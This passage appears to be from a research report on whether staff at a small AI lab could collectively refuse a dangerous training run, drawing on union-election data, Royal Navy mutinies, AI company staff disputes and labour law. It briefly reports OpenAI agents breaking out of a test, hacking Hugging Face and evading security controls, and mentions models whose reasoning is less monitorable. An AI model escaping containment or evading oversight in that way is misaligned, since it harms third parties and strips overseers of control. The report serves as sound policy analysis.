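| 10–24 | 38.4% | 17 | 2.3 |
| 25–49 | 39.6% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 50 or more | 48.4% | 100 | 0.5 |

The chart's title gives the dates as 2016–2017, but its source note lists elections from 2020 to 2022 and charges from 2019 to 2022. The later dates are almost certainly right, because the chart's figure of 48.4% doesn't match the institute's full report on 2016 and 2017. That report, *Unlawful* (McNicholas, Poydock and colleagues, 2019), found charges in 54.2% of elections with at least 50 workers. Truthout's *Employers Are Charged With Breaking Federal Labor Law*, a news article about the institute's later update, reports nearly 50% for units of more than 50 workers in elections filed between 2019 and 2022.

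An employer is therefore more likely to face a charge when the unit is large. But a worker deciding whether to campaign cares about her own risk, which is probably lower in a large unit. The risk per worker would be equal in units of six and 100 only if employers facing charges in the larger units retaliated against about ten times as many people as those in the smaller units.

Allegations of firing follow a similar pattern. The Economic Policy Institute's *Illegal firings charges occur in up to a quarter of union elections* reports them in 14% to 24% of all elections, depending on how broadly one defines a firing, and in 19% to 30% of completed elections with 50 or more workers. For 2016 and 2017, McNicholas and colleagues found them in 20% to 30% of elections overall and 27% to 41% of those in units of more than 60. These comparisons are rough, because the overall figures include petitions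 that never led to a vote.

The institute doesn't publish a firing rate for small units alone. Suppose the rate is 15% in a unit of ten, half the upper estimate of 30% for large units, and that employers who fire anyone fire one person. Each worker in the unit of ten would then have a 1.5% chance of being fired, compared with 0.3% in a unit of 100 at the 30% rate.

Each worker in a larger group faces less risk, but each worker's choice also matters less, so either group could be better placed to refuse. A unit of 100 has about 17 times as many workers as a unit of six, and its rate of charges is 1.6 times as high. Suppose it also has 1.6 times as many dismissals. If colleagues decide independently, as in the coin-flip model, the larger group has the advantage, because dismissals can rise up to about fourfold before it loses that advantage. If opinions move together as much as in real electorates,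 that limit falls to about 1.3-fold, so the smaller group has the advantage.

A charge is an allegation that the board's staff still have to investigate, so filing one doesn't establish that the employer broke the law. But many incidents never lead to a charge. McNicholas and colleagues cite research by Kate Bronfenbrenner on elections between 1999 and 2003. In that research, 30% to 40% of elections led to a charge, but unions alleged illegal conduct in 89% of the campaigns she surveyed.

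The method may also exaggerate how steeply charges rise with size. The 2019 report treated a charge as related to an election if the employer's name, city and state matched, and a larger workforce is more likely to produce an unrelated charge. Large campaigns may also have more help with filing. And if an employer fires the only organiser in a unit of eight and the campaign collapses before an election, the case is left out of the data. Correcting for these problems would probably raise the estimated risk in small units relative to large ones.

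The figures are hard to apply to a small lab, mainly because a small bargaining unit may belong to a large employer. Nine technicians may form a unit within a company of thousands, which could replace them far more easily than a nine-person company could. The charges are therefore weak evidence of whether employers hold back when they need every worker they have.

### Mutinies in the Royal Navy

A mutiny, unlike a union election, is itself a collective refusal. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion* (Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood, 2015) is a case-control study of 62 mutinies between 1740 and 1820 in which sailors seized a ship or stopped its normal operations. The comparison group came from a random sample of ships in years without a mutiny, of which 179 had usable records. The researchers looked for conditions that were more common on the mutinous ships.

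The researchers didn't include crew size in their statistical models. In their descriptive figures, mutinous ships averaged 1,000 tons and about 295 men, while the comparison ships averaged 710 tons. If anything, this suggests that larger crews were more rebellious. But larger warships probably sailed in fleets more often, and ships in fleets had higher odds of mutiny whichever other factors the researchers controlled for. They think this is because sailors in a fleet could bargain with senior naval authorities. A larger crew was also more likely to include somebody willing to start a mutiny.

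Sickness was the most important predictor of mutiny. The share of the crew who were sick was about three times as high on mutinous ships as on the others, and the risk of mutiny rose sharply once that share passed 10%. Sailors put up with a lot of hardship they expected, including forced recruitment and long service abroad. They were more likely to rebel after something unexpected, such as an outbreak of disease, a cut in rations or an accident at sea.

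Hechter and colleagues argue that such a shock makes it easier for people to act together, even without a leader or a plan, because everyone experiences it at the same moment. That probably helps a large group more than a small one whose members could easily have talked anyway. At a lab, an alarming test result that the whole staff saw might have the same effect.

The share of a crew who had served together before had no significant effect on the risk of mutiny in the main models. A larger proportion of Irish sailors, many of whom resented British rule, raised the risk, but least on ships where many of the crew had served together. The researchers suggest that captains found close-knit crews easier to govern. If the same is true of a small lab, its staff might be better able to organise a refusal but less inclined to.

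Nobody on a ship was anonymous. Hechter and colleagues consider this a serious handicap, since rebels elsewhere often depend on being hard to observe, but it also helped sailors judge which shipmates they could trust. Sailors used two methods to get commitments from those they trusted. One was the round robin, a letter of protest signed in a circle to hide who had signed first, because the navy punished ringleaders more severely than followers. The other was a secret oath, which was a real risk to swear because it was punishable by hanging. Sailors used letters or oaths in more than half of the mutinies.

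Employees at a lab could easily copy the round robin by listing their names alphabetically on a letter. That would hide who started the letter but not who signed it, and in a lab with 40 employees the leaders might still guess who organised it.

The organisers were often the men their ship needed most, but the navy still punished them. Petty officers, experienced sailors in charge of everyday work, made up about 30% of the 199 men the authorities identified as leading mutineers, but only 13% of the crews.

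Mutineers achieved at least one of their stated aims in about half of the cases, but courts imposed hanging or severe corporal punishment in more than two-thirds. At least a sixth of the mutinies must therefore have won something and still ended in severe punishment, so a successful refusal may not always protect the people who took part.

Harsh punishment could also provoke a mutiny. In the researchers' model, the risk fell slightly as floggings increased from zero to about the average, then rose at an increasing rate above it. The upturn was no longer statistically significant once they filled in missing punishment records, so the exact shape is uncertain. But an upturn fits the sailors' complaints, which were about excessive or arbitrary flogging rather than flogging itself. Lab leaders who dismissed someone for an obviously invented reason might turn more of the staff against them than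 they frightened into silence.

### What kept crews together at the Nore

The 1797 mutiny at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, is a better test of size because researchers could follow many crews through the same dispute. Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran (2016), in *The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action*, examined 33 ships with crews of 38 to 491 men, about 8,100 in total. The mutiny began in May, just as sailors at another anchorage, Spithead, were winning higher pay and a royal pardon after a month in which no crew had broken ranks. The Nore sailors demanded more than the Spithead settlement, and the government refused. It cut off their supplies and letters, placed guns on the shore, and offered to pardon crews that returned to duty. The mutiny had collapsed by mid-June.

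Crews held out for an average of 22 days, and the researchers looked for anything that made them give up sooner. Crew size had no significant effect, nor did the share of sailors who had served together before or the share whom the navy had forced to join. This is the most direct evidence on size from either mutiny study, but with only 33 ships, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

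Once officers had read the pardon to a crew, the risk that the crew would abandon the mutiny was 2.8 times as high. Each earlier departure by another ship raised that risk by about 17%. The mutiny's leaders had learned of the Spithead settlement and the pardon but kept the news from many of the crews. Where it got out, they suggested that the settlement was a fraud.

If the leaders of a 40-person lab made such an offer, promising to forgive everyone who returned to work by Friday, the whole staff would know within minutes, and the organisers could hardly prevent it. The staff would also know who had accepted, and each acceptance could make the rest less confident, much as each departing ship did at the Nore. Organisers at a lab of 4,000 couldn't hide a public offer either, but the staff would find it harder to tell whether a few people returning to work meant that the refusal was starting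 to collapse.

Crews also held out longer when a larger share of their men were committed mutineers. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of men whom officers later named as active mutineers roughly halved a crew's risk of giving up. This result is less secure than the one about the pardon, because it was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of three versions of the model, and officers might have named more men on the ships that had resisted longest.

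These active mutineers made up 6% of a crew on average, and never more than about a fifth. In a staff of 40, 6% would be two or three people. But the mutineers' influence at the Nore rested partly on force. They carried weapons, flogged some sailors who opposed them and rigged nooses as a warning, though they hanged nobody. A few committed employees at a lab could argue with their colleagues or shame them, but they couldn't physically stop anyone from going back to work.

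The oath also held crews together. On the *Leopard*, the organisers sounded men out one by one until they had 150 or 160, which they judged to be the stronger party. They then called in the others three or four at a time to swear the same oath. This resembles the majority pact described earlier, but swearing the oath exposed a sailor to the death penalty. Until he heard about the pardon and believed it, he had good reason to think he would be safe only if the whole mutiny succeeded. An employee who joins a refusal can usually go back to work the next morning, so a pledge at a lab would bind people much less tightly.

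The Nore mutineers formed what Olson would have called a federal group, in which each crew had its own committee and sent two delegates to a central council. This structure let the mutiny spread across thousands of men within weeks, but it also let ships leave one at a time. The crew of the *Clyde* left first, after its captain read out the pardon on 29 May, and the *San Fiorenzo* soon followed. Both ships had long-serving captains, few past desertions, and crews that seem to have been fairly content. Pfaff and colleagues conclude that these crews were more loyal to their own ship, including its officers, than to the fleet. Staff at a small lab who know the founders personally might feel a similar loyalty.

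The punishments afterwards fell mainly on the organisers. The navy hanged more than two dozen men. Two dozen is about 0.3% of the sailors at the Nore but about 7% of the 336 men whom officers named for prosecution. Large numbers therefore protected ordinary participants far better than leaders.

### A ship that nobody could leave

Sailors in the Royal Navy could not resign. Some could desert, but most who objected to their captain had to endure or resist him. An engineer who objects to a training run can go to another company, and if the most worried people at a lab leave first, those who remain may be too few or too contented to refuse. Being able to leave also limits what leaders can do to her. She might lose $9 million in share awards, whereas a mutineer could be hanged. Lab employees should therefore need a much weaker grievance than the sailors did to join a refusal, though they may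 also abandon it more readily.

Mutineers also had far more control over the work than most employees do. Officers were a small minority on every ship and could not sail it alone. At the Nore, the government had no other naval force in home waters that it trusted to retake the ships, and it didn't want to destroy valuable ships with its own officers aboard. The staff of the specialist lab have similar control over the work, but the staff of an automated lab would have less, because the lab could do more of its work without them.

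## What happened when AI company staff dissented

Staff at AI companies have openly opposed their leaders several times since 2018. Most of these disputes were at companies with thousands of employees, and the few at smaller companies mostly ended with people leaving.

### Google's military contracts

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of the roughly 85,000 people at Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse in 2019 and publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons.

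Less than 5% of the workforce had signed. That may have been enough because the contract Google gave up was small; executives reportedly valued it at about $9 million. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, says employees' leverage has always come from making controversial projects more trouble than they are worth. That is much easier with a small contract than with a company's main product.

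The employees stopped Google's part in Maven, but Palantir took over the contract. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the US military has reportedly used the system for targeting in the Iran war. Google removed its promise about weapons from its website in February 2025. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018.

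A 2024 protest went much worse for the staff. Google employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government and military. Google, whose parent then employed about 180,000 people, kept the contract and fired protesters. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) puts the number fired at 28, while Lovely gives 50, probably because Google fired a second group several days after the first.

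The 50 people Google fired were less than 0.03% of its 180,000 staff, but only dozens took part in the sit-ins, so a participant's risk of being fired was very high. Signing a petition with 4,000 others in 2018 had been far safer. It is unclear which difference between the two protests decided the outcome, because the Nimbus contract was much larger, the protesters were fewer and more disruptive, and Google had less reason to worry about people leaving.

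The dismissals made the Nimbus contract better known inside the company. Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind in London, first learned of it from the news that Google had fired people over it, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She had nobody to organise with at the time, so she bought a Palestine hoodie and wore it to the office. She later helped organise a union.

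In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. More than 600 Google employees then asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Both companies signed Pentagon deals anyway. The terms exclude mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that the companies have no right to veto the government's decisions about how to use the technology.

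The 600 signers were about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, a much smaller share than had opposed Maven. Google's competitors were also willing to do the work. Seven companies reached agreements with the Pentagon, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's leaders made the decision to refuse, so it is little evidence of what staff can make leaders do.

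### The union at Google DeepMind

After these petitions failed, some of DeepMind's London staff tried to form a union. In spring 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted supported asking for recognition, which would let the union bargain for at least 1,000 people. The union has not said how many members voted, and Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted. The employees want Google to restore its promise about weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

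Google declined the request for union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A company spokesperson described it as a request to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). None of the employees' main demands is about those subjects, so they could win recognition and still have no formal say over military work.

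By 1 December, the office had grown to about 1,200 people and an election was approaching, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The organisers hoped more than half the staff would vote. If 601 people voted, 301 votes would be enough to win, which is about a quarter of the office.

Steinhorn's sources, who support the union, believe they have unusual leverage because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. They want to unionise soon, before automation lets managers claim that researchers are easy to replace. Staff have discussed "research strikes" as a possible next step, in which they would stop making significant improvements to Gemini, Google's AI model, but continue minor updates so that managers would not notice. Such a slowdown would be much easier to spot in a lab of forty, where everyone knows what everyone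 else is working on, than in an office of 1,200, where a manager might put a researcher's slow month down to bad luck.

Liguori eventually acted alone. The day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October over the company's military contracts. She also published DeepMind's employment contract, which forbids researchers from ever disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is now looking to amend that clause, including for people who have already signed it.

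If DeepMind changes the contract clause, one departing engineer will have won a concession, although hundreds of petition signers won none. But changing a clause is a much smaller concession than cancelling a Pentagon deal. Liguori herself did not think resignations and petitions were enough, and said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

### When OpenAI's staff defeated the board

The most successful staff refusal at an AI company happened at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left the board.

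Employees had reason to think signing was safe. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they would not be out of work if the threat failed. Most of the senior managers, who were best placed to punish signers, signed too. Staff also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed without Altman.

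The episode shows that a staff of hundreds can organise within days. The news reached everyone at once, as did the shocks that preceded naval mutinies. Over 90% of employees were prepared to leave, so the board risked being left with a company that couldn't function.

The letter is much weaker evidence that staff can refuse a chief executive. The employees were supporting their chief executive against a handful of directors, most of whom did not work at OpenAI. In a dispute over a dangerous training run, the chief executive would probably be on the other side, along with many of the managers whose signatures made this letter safe to sign. A similar revolt could even help a chief executive go ahead with a run that the board wanted to stop.

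### A letter the chief executives agreed with

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI. They made up between 5% and 9% of the company's staff.

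In September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea of pacing. It is unclear how much the petition contributed. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, places the endorsements after the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose public warning about human extinction spread widely. Coxon was reacting to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The petition may have shown the chief executives that many of their staff already agreed with Coxon, but they might have endorsed the idea without it.

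The endorsements also committed the companies to little, because the petition asked governments to act, and governments might not. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports that Altman told reporters in September that investing more in safety would let OpenAI keep improving its models' capabilities "a lot". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, but only after its agents evaded security controls in further incidents. A petition that asks a company to support regulation of the whole industry is therefore a poor test of whether staff could make their own leaders cancel a training run.

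### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

All three had been prominent in debates about safety. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, and had coined the term "pacing".

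During the summer, Balesni and some colleagues had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had drafted a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he had removed the company's secrets first.

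On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

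The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They and Greenblatt deny being The Information's source, and the three say the article harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). He says he was told only that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing.

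Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, and reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message.

On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They asked the company to bring in outside auditors as promised, ensure that people can still monitor its models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They wrote that if conduct "considered normal last month" was now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

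OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it does not dismiss anyone for doing so. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that the three had each broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

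Outsiders cannot settle this from public information. In OpenAI's favour, the researchers had criticised it openly for some time without being dismissed. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. A company may also have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against former employees. In the researchers' favour, OpenAI has never said publicly what they did. It has also told journalists that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals and that it had no problem with Wang's email access as such, which leaves the reasons unclear.

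OpenAI said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that it would say this whether or not it meant it. In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, but he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

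Neither side claims that OpenAI dismissed the three for signing "Pacing the Frontier". Hundreds of other OpenAI employees signed it, and the two sides disagree mainly about contact with outsiders. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about how risky it is to sign a large petition.

The OpenAI dismissals mainly show how little a large headcount protects people whom a leak inquiry singles out. OpenAI had thousands of employees, but once its investigators suspected a particular outsider, they could concentrate on the few who talked to him. Measures that employees take to protect themselves can also count against them. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, but he and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited such messages as a reason for the dismissals.

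The three people dismissed are well under 0.1% of OpenAI's staff. But an employee who works with outside safety groups will compare herself with others who do the same, and if there are 30 of them, OpenAI dismissed a tenth in an afternoon. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Wang worries that employees will not tell auditors what is really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are interested parties. Still, the fear they describe would be reasonable whichever account is true, because nobody outside the inquiry knows exactly which conduct led to the dismissals.

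The researchers' letter ended by recalling "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023. This time there was no similar revolt. Mowshowitz noted soon after the dismissals that current employees had not commented. They had much less information than in 2023 and could not judge who was right, and no executive was leading them or offering them all another job.

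On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and gave the company until 13 November to answer. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood. The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end all such work, but it did not. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

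### Disputes at smaller companies

In late 2020 and early 2021, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, left with his sister Daniela and perhaps ten colleagues to found Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and the company's direction. OpenAI was still fairly small, with between 100 and 200 employees, so it may have lost around a tenth of its staff, including some of the main developers of GPT-3.

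OpenAI carried on and released ChatGPT two years later. As far as public accounts show, the group did not threaten to leave to win a concession, so nobody knows whether a threat would have worked. Investors were willing to fund a new lab, so the group's members could pursue their own approach there instead of fighting for it at OpenAI. When they left, OpenAI also lost some of the people most likely to object to its later decisions.

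DeepMind's attempt to leave Google was closer to a bargaining dispute. When its founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any human-level AI DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015. Lovely, drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* and a *New York Times* report, writes that the founders grew worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

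DeepMind had several hundred employees by then and belonged to a company with tens of thousands, so it was not a small independent lab. Still, the staff got more money, which fits the idea that leaders will pay people who are hard to replace instead of punishing them. But the founders did not get independence, and the promise about military use did not last.

The departures from Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence add little evidence, since the people who left seem mainly to have been changing jobs. There is apparently no well-documented case of staff at an AI company with fewer than 200 employees refusing together in order to change their leaders' decision.

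### What the cases say about a staff of forty

The table sets out the disputes in order of date. Headcounts for Google are those of Alphabet as a whole.

| Dispute | Workforce | Who acted | Demand | Outcome | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's attempt to leave Google, 2017 | Several hundred at DeepMind | The founders | Independence from Google | Google raised pay and DeepMind stayed | None reported |
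| Project Maven, 2018 | About 85,000 | About 4,000 signed; about a dozen resigned | End the contract | Google let it lapse | None reported |
| Departures that led to Anthropic, 2020–21 | 100–200 at OpenAI | Perhaps a dozen | No public ultimatum | They founded a rival | None reported |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | About 770 at OpenAI | More than 700 | Reinstate Altman; board to resign | Altman returned; most of the board left | None reported |
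| Project Nimbus, 2024 | About 180,000 | Dozens | End the contract | Google kept it | 28 to 50 |
| Letters on military use, 2026 | About 190,000 at Google; 4,500 at OpenAI | Nearly 1,000 at Google and over 100 at OpenAI; then over 600 at Google | Limits on military use; no classified work | Both companies signed Pentagon deals | None reported |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | 1,000–1,200 in London | 98% of an unknown number of voters | Union recognition; a say over military work | Google declined; election due | None reported |
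| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Perhaps 14,000–17,000 across the labs | 1,386, including 394 at OpenAI | Government action to slow AI | Two chief executives endorsed the idea | None reported for signing |
| OpenAI safety researchers, 2026 | 4,500–8,000 at OpenAI | Three | Readable models; outside oversight | OpenAI says it agrees | All three, for disputed reasons |

Several of these disputes involved small groups, but those groups were not in the same position as a small lab's staff. Google can easily do without 40 employees, just as a large company can do without a small bargaining unit. The 28 people it dismissed in 2024 were about one in 6,400 of its employees, but would be 70% of a company of 40. Google's treatment of protesters is therefore weak evidence of what the leaders of a small company would risk doing.

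A small group in a large company also has thousands of colleagues who might join it. Google's leaders had to consider how the rest of the workforce would react to the dismissals, and some people, like Liguori, became more active. At a company of 40, the group may have few colleagues left to win over, but those few could be enough to stop the work.

Google could drop Maven with little loss of revenue. At a lab with one product, cancelling the next training run might put the whole business at risk, so its leaders would resist more strongly. They would also work with the dissenters every day, which could make them more willing to listen or more likely to see dissent as a betrayal.

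Some of these differences would help a small company's staff and others would hurt them, so readers cannot simply adjust the large-company cases up or down to predict what would happen at a small one. Those cases are more useful for understanding particular steps in a dispute, such as a leak inquiry.

### Disputes that stay private

The known cases are also a biased sample, because outsiders hear about a dispute when employees publish a letter, a journalist finds a source, or someone loses a job. If the staff of a small lab privately persuaded their leaders to postpone a training run, outsiders would probably never know. They also wouldn't hear about employees who wanted to object but were too frightened to try.

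Contracts can also keep disputes private. DeepMind's researchers had promised never to disparage the company, and the terms became widely known only because Liguori published them.

The public record could understate how often staff win if their victories are less likely to become known than dismissals. Suppose small labs have had 100 disputes, of which staff won 50 quietly and leaders ended 50 with dismissals. If 5% of the victories and 50% of the dismissals became public, outsiders would know of about 28 disputes and would conclude that staff win 9% of the time instead of 50%. The record could also overstate how often staff win, if staff announced their victories and dismissed employees signed agreements to keep quiet.

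Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*. The warning would probably not have become public if the agents had never broken out.

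## Laws, conditional pledges and alliances across companies

The staff of a forty-person lab can agree on a refusal in one meeting, but their leaders can also quickly work out who organised it. Secret pledges, support from staff at other labs and laws against retaliation might reduce the risk to the organisers without making the staff harder to organise.

### Rules with a minimum number of staff

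The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires private companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law. The company must keep the reporter's identity confidential, acknowledge her report within seven days and tell her within another three months what it is doing about it. A lab of 40 needs no such channel unless a sector-specific EU law or its own government requires one, so a lab that shrank from 4,000 staff to 40 could close the channel it had.

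The Directive bans retaliation by employers of any size. An employee is protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe her information was true and used one of the permitted routes. She can skip the internal channel and go straight to a public authority, which may be safer at a lab with 40 employees.

In Great Britain, a union can use the legal procedure for compulsory recognition only if the employer and any associated companies employ at least 21 workers. An independent lab of 20 is therefore too small. An average of at least 21 over the previous 13 weeks also qualifies, so if a lab cut its staff from 40 to 20 overnight, the union would still have about 12 weeks to make its request. Recognition alone would not give staff a say over a training run, as the dispute at DeepMind showed.

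California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to companies based on computing power and revenue rather than headcount. Its ban on retaliation covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. A lab of 40 would need more than $12.5 million in revenue per employee to pass that threshold, nearly twice Anthropic's recent figure.

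| Rule | What it depends on | A lab of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| EU internal reporting channel | 50 workers | Usually not required |
| EU ban on retaliation | No minimum size | Applies |
| British union recognition procedure | 21 workers | Available |
| US right to act together | Excludes supervisors and managers | Available to the remaining staff |
| California protection for reporting catastrophic risks | Computing power and the employee's job | Applies to staff with certain safety duties |
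| California anonymous channel | Revenue above $500 million | Required only above that revenue |

Most of these rules protect people who report something, rather than people who refuse to work on it. An engineer in the EU could report an illegal training run and then lose her job for refusing to launch it. A reckless run may also be legal, and then the Directive doesn't protect her report either.

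### Acting together under American law

The *National Labor Relations Act* of 1935 gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". According to *Employee Rights*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, this right covers as few as two employees acting together. It also covers one employee who speaks for others or is trying to start a group action. An engineer may therefore have legal protection while she sounds out her colleagues, which is when working in a small staff exposes her most.

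But the action must concern the terms and conditions of employment. Staff have a clear claim if they fear for their own safety at work, but a weaker one if they fear that a model will harm the public. In the second case, they might do better to demand the right to decline such work without penalty, as the union at DeepMind has.

The Act also doesn't guarantee that strikers keep their jobs. American employers can generally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over economic demands, and the Act mentions strikers "who are not entitled to reinstatement". The power to replace strikers matters little at a lab that cannot find replacements, but a lot at one where AI systems can already do their work.

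### Whether people who direct AI agents lose these rights

The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines broadly. Anyone who can use independent judgment to assign work to other employees, discipline them or effectively recommend hiring someone may count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* describes a 2006 case in which the board ruled that 12 hospital nurses were supervisors because they assigned colleagues to patients and tasks.

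In a small organisation, this exclusion can remove almost everyone. In one NLRB case, eight directors and one human resources associate wanted to unionise. A regional official found that all eight directors were supervisors and dismissed the petition, because one person cannot form a bargaining unit.

Directing AI agents should not make an engineer a supervisor, because the definition requires authority over "other employees" and the Act describes employees as individuals. A team leader might regain her rights under the Act if agents replaced all the people she used to supervise. Courts have had little reason to consider this question, though, and could disagree.

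Courts also exclude managers from labour law's protection, but Proskauer's *Fine Line*, a law firm's summary of a recent ruling, says that a manager must have real authority to make and carry out company policy. In that case, *NLRB v. Constellis, LLC*, a security company had dismissed an employee who repeatedly complained about unsafe working conditions. The company said that it had dismissed him for insubordination and that he wasn't protected anyway because he was a manager. The court read the exclusion narrowly, partly because people in his role couldn't decide for themselves whether a student stayed in the training programme.

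By that standard, an engineer who decides how her agents run an experiment is probably still an employee. The Act expressly covers professionals whose work requires judgment. But someone who decides which models the lab trains or releases looks more like a manager, and in an automated lab those decisions may be most of the work left to people. An employee with the right to approve a training run would have more power over it, but she might lose the legal protection she needs to refuse.

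Deciding whether certain staff are supervisors can take years. In a dispute described in Duane Morris' *Union Election Petition at Shipping Company Dismissed*, the hearing on this question lasted 13 days. The regional director took almost two years to decide, then dismissed the petition.

### Laws about reporting AI risks

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whom California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, whereas other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that certain kinds of AI misuse or malfunction could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident,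 or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

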